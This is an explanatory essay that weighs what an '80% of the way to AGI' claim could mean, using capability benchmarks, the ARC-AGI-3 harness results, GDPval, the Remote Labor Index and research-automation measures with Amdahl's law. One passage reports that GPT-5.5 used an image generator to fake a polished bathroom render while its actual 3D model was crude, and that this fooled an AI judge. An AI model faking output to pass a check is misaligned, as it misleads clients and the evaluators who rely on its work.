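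Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise gaps:

M(p) = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p sets how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest domain score as p approaches negative infinity. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth gets 91% under the ordinary average, 79% under the geometric mean, 53% under the harmonic mean, and 10% if only the weakest domain counts.

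Fourati averaged the results for p between −1 and 1 and got 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (The paper uses a slightly older ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5.) The 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number and got a geometric mean of 16%. An even smaller number would have produced a lower result. Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But that test measures only one kind of reasoning. GPT-6 scored 95% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the nonprofit behind the test, and that score doesn't show that GPT-6 had hardly any weaknesses left.

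The stricter averages can rise sharply when a single very weak ability improves. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%, with its other scores unchanged, would lift its ordinary average from 57% to 60% but its geometric mean from zero to 54%. Fourati simulated this kind of change and labelled the result "GPT-6?", but it is not a score of the real GPT-6.

Whether to use the average or the weakest domain depends on how well one ability can replace another. A model that cannot store long-term memories can keep written notes instead. Good notes may be enough for a tax return, but they are probably a poor substitute for the judgement an employee develops over two years with the same difficult client. The right measure for most work therefore lies somewhere between the average and the weakest domain, and exactly where depends partly on the software around the model.

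The missing points also differ in difficulty. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, went through GPT-5's gaps one by one. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, compared with an average of 88.9% for people. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close that gap and most of the others, including the high rate at which GPT-5 made up facts. They thought memory storage needed a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the original paper, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

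*Continual Learning*, a more sceptical essay on the same gap, argues that no one can forecast progress on an ability that has stayed at zero, because there is no trend to extend. That seems too strong, since researchers can make progress on memory before a grader awards the first point. But with no trend in memory scores, the overall rise from 27% to 57% is little help in predicting how long the last ten points will take.

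### Google DeepMind's profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the weighting problem by not calculating a total. The Google DeepMind paper, co-written by Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

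They propose to give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, the system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. An 80 for reasoning would mean that the system reasons better than 80% of the sample, which is different from having 80% of human reasoning ability.

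Burnell and colleagues say that any system below the median person in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. That would include a system that beats the median in eight of the ten faculties, though counting faculties would put it 80% of the way to AGI. They don't treat beating the median in all ten as conclusive either, and would want further scrutiny even of their most demanding example, a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

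No real model has a profile yet. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing evaluations. Chen could have used the general idea for his August estimate, but there was no result for him to look up.

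Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in memory aids and other tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts, the parts may be hard to separate, and customers use them together. They admit that, oddly, this means a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, since a history quiz measures searching rather than memory if the system can search the web. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

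### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

A test of learning shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal, then reach the goal in few actions. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

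People can solve every game, but they don't all play efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

AI models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May. On 24 July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and people quoted two scores for it, 99.9% and 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms both scores, which ARC Prize got by running the same model on the same games with two different harnesses.

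The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, it lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from earlier moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
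|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with its reasoning effort set to none than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. OpenAI reports a score of 7.8% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ARC Prize's official harness, without the Provider Adapter's features. Comparing that score with Astra's 62.7% is fairer than comparing it with Astra's 99.9%, which would be misleading, and still shows a huge improvement in under two months.

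OpenAI had explained the effect in July. In the then-official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work the game out again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

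Both positions are reasonable, because the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer gets, and to the charter, which uses the word "systems". It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, since a human player who forgot every thought after each move, except for what was on a notepad, would also do badly. Still, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and by that criterion Astra fell some way short.

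A fair comparison can allow a model only so much help. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

The harness supplied memory within a game, which is much less than the long-term storage that GPT-5 lacked. Neither harness tests whether Astra would remember a game a month later or play better after learning from a hundred earlier games. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class compaction as another contortion, while Burnell and colleagues would count it as part of the system. The disagreement matters little for a job that takes only a few hours.

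ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but did not claim it was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. By late November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so the test could measure little further progress.

### Could Chen's 80% be an ability count?

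GPT-5 scored 57% on the AGI Score, so a model would need 23 more points to reach 80%. Astra's most impressive results would add few of those points. Its 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would add nothing, because the scale stops at the level of a proficient, well-educated adult and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Its results in learning unfamiliar games would add little, because that skill falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was missing only three points.

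At least 20 of the 23 points would have to come from abilities other than mathematics and reasoning. Among those, GPT-5 was missing 10 points for long-term memory storage and 30 for the rest, mostly working memory, factual reliability, vision, hearing and speed. A model could therefore reach 80% without any long-term memory storage, through the kind of steady engineering that Khoja and Hiscott expected. Astra may have done so. OpenAI could also have run the tests privately, though Chen said nothing to suggest it.

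An ability count could therefore support the 80% figure, but only as a weaker claim than the one Chen seems to have made. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition concerns human-level AI and doesn't measure economic value. Under the charter, a system might qualify as AGI without being able to judge music, since few jobs require it. It might also score 90% on the ability count and still not qualify, if it lacks an ability that most jobs need.

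## Counting economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that autonomously outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Chen may therefore have been estimating how much of the economy's work OpenAI's models can do.

"Most" needs only just over half. If the endpoint is 50% of the work and the start is a machine that can do none of it, a company 80% of the way there has a system that outperforms people at

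0.8 × 50% = 40%

of economically valuable work. Someone who takes "most" to mean a comfortable majority, say 75%, gets 60% instead.

Chen could also have meant that OpenAI's models outperform people at 80% of all economically valuable work. But models that did so autonomously would already be AGI under the charter, which requires only that they outperform people at most such work, or just over 50%. Being 80% of the way to that threshold would mean outperforming people at about 40% of the work, so 40% fits the charter better. The 80% figure could still hold without the condition of autonomy, if the models do that share of the work well when a person supervises them. It would then measure how broad the models' abilities are, but not how close they are to working alone.

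The percentage also depends on whether "work" means tasks or jobs. If ten jobs have five tasks each, a system that outperforms people at four of the five tasks in every job can do 80% of the tasks but can't take over any of the jobs.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark designed to cover a wide range of professions. Chen certainly knew of it, since the paper thanks him.

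GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the paper selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o labeled every task listed for an occupation in a US Department of Labor database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones.

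Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product an expert made in response, such as a legal document, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The median task takes an expert four hours, and the longest takes about 600 hours.

Other professionals from the same occupation grade a model by comparing its work with the human expert's, without being told which is which. They use a public subset of 220 tasks and spend over an hour on each comparison. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the model's work to be as good as the expert's or better. Two graders who see the same pair agree about 71% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on personal judgement.

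In the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5.

These models were about a year old by the time Chen spoke, and OpenAI had still not published a GDPval score for Astra on 28 October 2026, when EconoTimes reported on the model's ARC-AGI-3 results. OpenAI called Astra state-of-the-art at professional work and published other results, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra would not necessarily have scored much higher on GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a broad index of intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1.

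### Why a win-or-tie rate isn't a share of the economy

A GDPval score of 80% would not mean that an OpenAI model could do 80% of the economy's work, or even 80% of the work in the 44 occupations GDPval covers.

Even a model that won every comparison would have been tested only in the 44 occupations, which account for less than a third of the more than $10 trillion American workers earn each year. The tasks also cover only part of the work in those occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work, communication between people, and anything that needs proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

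A GDPval request also comes with everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to look in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Models' win rates were also highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

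GDPval also gives full credit for ties, but the charter requires a system to outperform people. A model that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anyone.

The biggest gap is probably autonomy. A win rate of 80% means that one product in five is worse than the expert's, and the employer doesn't know in advance which one. Somebody has to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this costs when a professional tries the model once, checks its product and redoes the task by hand if necessary:

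expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time the professional takes to review its output, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the total comes to 360 minutes, and the professional finishes just 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

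If the win rate rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the total falls to 194 minutes. The professional would then be about twice as fast, which would be a huge gain for an economy. But someone would still spend nearly two hours reviewing each product, so the model would not be doing 80% of the job on its own.

The formula also counts all failures equally, though some are much worse than others. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the expert's. They rated about 3% catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so it produced a catastrophic product in about one of every 55 tasks.

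### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gives a very different picture. It uses 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork who sold the researchers samples of past work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, video animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost their clients a median of $200.

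An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, though agreement was easier because nearly all the agents' work failed.

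In 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1% because, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The best score grew about sixfold in under a year, but GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in those results, still failed at 15 of every 16 projects.

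Better models explain only part of the increase. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. Including this help seems fair when measuring what AI can do, since a company that wanted to automate this work would use the best set-up it could get.

### Why the two tests disagree

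In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on one of the two tests and 1.7% on the other. The standards sound similar, since both require the AI's product to be at least as good as a professional's. So most of the difference must come from the tasks themselves.

A complete project can fail in more places than a single task. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a model gets each part right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right in about 11% of projects (0.8^10). To complete 80% of projects, it would have to get each part right about 98% of the time. This example is simplified, since in real projects one mistake often causes another and some mistakes don't matter to the client, but it shows how a model could do well on short tasks and still fail most whole projects.

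The failures Mazeika and colleagues found fit this explanation fairly well. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. But the most common problem, at 46%, was poor quality.

The two benchmarks also cover different types of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects that a worker has to judge by eye or ear. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end software development, one of the things AI does best, because evaluators could not easily assess it on their platform. Its score therefore probably understates what models could do across all remote work. Its exclusion of tutoring, team projects and other work that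 requires dealing with people probably has the opposite effect.

Missing context explains less of the gap than one might expect, because freelancers on the Remote Labor Index, like the GDPval experts, supplied briefs with enough information to finish the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected AI to become more useful in practice as it progressed on both tests, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

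Adding up the length of tasks also doesn't measure how much of the economy's work AI can do. Success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models failed at some tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music and play-testing a real-time game, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon, which works well for software, therefore can't be converted into a share of the economy's work.

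Epoch AI came closer to testing an ordinary job by giving models the work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average score, 65% on a grading rubric that gives credit for partly successful work. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors to both leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

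If Chen's 80% was an average of partial credit, it is quite believable for Astra or the model after it. A claim that OpenAI could hand over 80% of jobs to AI, or even 40%, would be much harder to believe.

The choice of grader can also inflate the figure. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent that it had calibrated on older models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.3% that people passed. One project called for a drawing and renders of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking render, but its actual 3D model was crude, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could safely use one to tell whether a new model is better than the last, but it would be a poor way to measure how much of the work a model can do.

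### Brockman's 20% and 80%

Greg Brockman has used the figure of 80% for work too. In an interview from April 2026, which Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that new models had gone from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". He was answering a question about December 2025, when many programmers began to trust AI to write code for hours without interruption. (In the same interview he put OpenAI "70-80%" of the way to AGI, which was a separate estimate.)

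Brockman said "your" to a journalist, but both of his examples came from programming. In the first, he tested AI by asking it to build a website that had once taken him months to make by hand. During 2025 it needed about four hours and several prompts to get the site right, and in December it succeeded with one prompt. The second example was an OpenAI engineer who used to find the models useless for low-level systems work. By the spring, the engineer could give them a design document and get back a working implementation with performance measurements.

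Brockman was most likely thinking of the tasks of people who already use AI heavily at a computer, especially software engineers. Those tasks are a small and unusual part of the economy, and they exclude the ones nobody would think of giving to an AI. He didn't mention a survey or a count. The 80% figure may well be accurate for how his colleagues' work changed that winter.

The same change barely showed up on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2, released that December, completed 2.5% of the projects, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5. Both results can be right, because few of those projects resemble the work of an OpenAI engineer. But the difference between them makes it unsafe to apply an 80% estimate for programming to work in general.

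Doing a task is also different from doing it unsupervised. Brockman told Kantrowitz that people who use AI agents remain accountable for the result and "cannot abdicate responsibility". Someone who delegates 80% of their tasks to an AI system and checks every one saves a lot of time, but the system isn't yet highly autonomous.

### Counting by tasks, hours or wages

The share of work AI can do also depends on how much weight each task gets. The table shows an imaginary month of work at a small architecture firm. AI can do the letters and invoices as well as the staff can, but not the drawings or the site visits.

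| Work | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Pay per hour | Total pay | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 60 | 1/6 | 10 | $25 | $250 | Yes |
| Invoices | 20 | 1/2 | 10 | $30 | $300 | Yes |
| Drawings | 15 | 4 | 60 | $60 | $3,600 | No |
| Site visits | 5 | 8 | 40 | $50 | $2,000 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | | **120** | | **$6,150** | |

AI can do 80 of the firm's 100 tasks (80%), but those tasks account for only 20 of the 120 hours (17%) and $550 of the $6,150 in pay (9%). Excluding the site visits because they are physical raises the shares to 84% of tasks, 25% of hours and 13% of pay.

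Short, routine tasks are common and AI tends to learn them early, so counting tasks will often give the highest estimate of its progress. The charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting tasks by wages or by what customers pay. In the 2025 results of Mazeika and colleagues, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth, or 1.2%. Weighting can also reverse a ranking, since Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

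GDPval's win-or-tie rate weights every comparison equally, but the tasks differ widely in value. At ordinary wages, the median task in the full set is worth about $150 and the most valuable about $32,000. Failing that one task could lose more value than succeeding at 200 median tasks would gain.

Wages also have a drawback as a measure, because once AI can do a task cheaply, people stop paying much for it and its share of the economy's wages shrinks. If AI did all the letters and invoices at the architecture firm, the firm would pay wages only for work that AI can't do. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing each project at what the human freelancer charged. A share of economically valuable work has to be measured with fixed prices like these, or AI progress would keep moving the endpoint further away.

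Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a benchmark on shares of GDP, because AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where intelligence pays especially well. Their own benchmark covers chip design, finance, law, biology and similar fields, and the best model scores 12%. Their benchmark may be a sensible guide for investors, but OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, not just the most profitable.

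Physical work could make more difference than any of these choices. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both exclude it, and Brockman was talking about tasks on a computer. The charter makes no such exception. Suppose physical work earns 40% of all wages. A system that outperformed people at 80% of computer work would then outperform them at

0.8 × 60% = 48%

of all work, which is just short of "most". So Chen could have meant 80% of computer work without implying that OpenAI already had AGI. But OpenAI would then have been 48/50, or 96%, of the way to the charter's endpoint, and a single further improvement might have been enough to reach it.

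If Chen meant 80% of the way, the models would need to outperform people at 40% of all work. Because they can't do physical work, they would have to outperform people at two thirds of all computer work (40/60), without supervision. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one Chen's colleagues were showing off in August, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Two thirds of computer work looks like too much for any model the public has seen.

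## Counting the research that AI can do

Chen is OpenAI's chief research officer, so AI research is the work he knows best. OpenAI has set dated goals for automating that work, and by late August 2026 its leaders believed they had met the first one. Chen might well have started from those goals when he put a number on the company's progress.

### From intern to researcher

OpenAI announced the goals in October 2025. According to The Decoder, Pachocki planned for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, and for a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as wanting to build an automated researcher and define what that means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

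Chen's 80% could therefore measure progress toward an automated researcher, but that isn't the charter's endpoint. AI research is one fairly small occupation, and a system could do all of it without being able to do most other jobs. The two endpoints are close together only if an automated researcher would quickly invent whatever else AGI needs.

OpenAI's description of the researcher has also become more modest, which brings the endpoint closer without any improvement in the models. *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that Altman and Pachocki (2026) published on OpenAI's site in June, made the automated researcher one of the company's three main goals. Their "internal belief" about March 2028 was that "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working "in tandem with our own researchers". The word "may" makes this a possibility rather than a goal, and a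 "significant fraction" could be a quarter or nine tenths. A system that works in tandem with people is also less independent than one that runs its own projects. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an automated researcher that can work under human supervision.

By OpenAI's definition, some of the intern's tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), so it would have to do more than longer tasks of the same kind.

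Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar transition among human employees. New staff fix bugs that others have described. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. OpenAI's intern does the junior work and perhaps some of the mid-level work, while an automated researcher would also have to choose the problems.

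### What the intern did at OpenAI

The August accounts of Astra describe work that starts with a researcher's idea, for example that a different mix of training data would improve a model's reasoning. The system turns the idea into code that works with the company's existing software, runs the experiment and reports the result. The researcher then decides whether to follow it up. Reproducing a week of a researcher's work, as Astra reportedly could, is easier than doing it for the first time, because somebody already knows that the experiment works and roughly what the answer should be.

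*‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman used those words on 29 September to announce that OpenAI had reached its goal. He was speaking at DevDay, the company's conference for software developers. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI and first author of the GDPval paper, followed him on stage and said that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. So they need help or fail on the rest. That is compatible with working "under human direction", and many human interns do no better. But OpenAI's definition of the intern, unlike METR's time horizon, doesn't include a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how often a system has to succeed to qualify.

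OpenAI's data on its own researchers show that its coding agents still needed human direction. The data cover coding agents in general, not Astra alone. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and open-ended research probably produces many of those.

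By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Agents therefore supplied 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%, up from less than half in May. That share is close to Chen's 80%, but it measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad approach adds a full workday to the total. If every researcher ran ten agents throughout the workday, the agents' share would rise to 91%, whether or not research went any faster.

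OpenAI sorted its AI agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The paper divides the work of an AI company's researchers into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

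### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic has published a direct estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

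Anthropic defined "led" using Epoch AI's scale, which rates how far AI has automated a task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works on its own). The table combines the scale's definitions with the August results, which come from *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Rating | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
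| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | At least about 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or a real speed-up of work that a person mostly does | Less than 10% |

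To get these shares, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the rating.

A model from the same family therefore judged how much of the work Claude had done. The result still has some value, but AI judges can be generous, as one was on the Remote Labor Index. Human ratings wouldn't settle the question either, since Epoch AI calls its own ratings of current AI systems "quite subjective". The scores also depend on how a company divides its work into tasks. If AI can write the code for an experiment but can't choose the experiment, the work might score a 3 as one task, or a 4 and a 1 as two.

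The same data could support very different headline figures. AI contributes large parts of more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, leads about 26% of it, and does none of it autonomously. Averaging the ratings would repeat the mistake of treating OpenAI's five levels as equal steps. The average would be about 3.2 out of 5, or 63%, if all the work below level 3 were at level 2.

A threshold can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose Claude already did large parts of many tasks in February, and people only had to join them together. A modest improvement in reliability could then have moved all those tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months. The rise from under 1% to 26% is still impressive, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

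### Amdahl's law

Even if AI did 80% of the research at OpenAI, the remaining 20% would limit how much faster the company could go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it applies to any process in which only some of the steps get faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. If a research project used to take 100 days, and AI can now do 80 days of that work 10 times as fast, those 80 days become 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days and the speedup is 100/28, or about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup could never be more than 5.

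| Share of time automated | Speedup if that part goes 2 times as fast | Speedup if it goes 10 times as fast | Most the speedup can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating the first 80% of research therefore makes it at most 5 times as fast, but automating another 15% raises the limit to 20 times. If Chen was thinking of a share of research, most of the possible acceleration was still to come. In its account of its own research, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In the 100-day project, the unautomated work still takes 20 days, but its share of the total time grows from 20% to 71% (20/28).

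The share of research that AI can do has to be measured in time rather than tasks. The imaginary architecture firm could hand over 80 of its 100 monthly tasks to AI, but those tasks took only a sixth of its hours, so the month's work could go at most 1.2 times as fast. The same problem arises with programming in AI research. Kwa, a METR researcher who has written about Anthropic's productivity, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. In that case, if programmers spend half their time on other work, even instant coding can at most double their output.

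The law also gives a rough way to test claims about automation against a company's rate of progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main finding, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration (a figure unrelated to Chen's 80%) to AI assistance, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

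With 80% of research automated and that part going 10 times as fast, Amdahl's law would predict 3.6. The 26% that Claude led can't explain the result either, because even if Claude did that work instantly, the speedup would be only 1.4. But if AI merely doubled the speed of the 90% of work to which it contributed large parts, the speedup would be

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2) = 1.8

The exact match is partly luck, because it depends on assuming the doubling and treating shares of Anthropic's work as shares of time. It still fits METR's explanation. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

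The estimate of 2 is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Even at the top of the range, Anthropic's research was speeding up less than would be expected if AI were doing 80% of it 10 times as fast.

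### When the steps change

Amdahl's law assumes that a project has the same steps before and after automation. That is a good assumption for a computer program, but the steps in research can change more easily.

Suppose a team has time to test only five of its 50 ideas, so it spends 20 days choosing the most promising. If agents make tests much quicker to run, the team can test all 50 and skip most of the choosing. The 20 days that looked fixed then shrink too, and the project can go more than 5 times as fast. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI, where the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI cautions that it also had much more computing power than in 2025. Most of the extra experiments could also be poor ones that nobody would have run when each took more work.

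Some research steps may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising a project's key findings, which AI systems might not need if they had other ways of communicating with each other. It also says future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. In that case, a list of today's tasks would miss most of the work, and so would a percentage based on that list.

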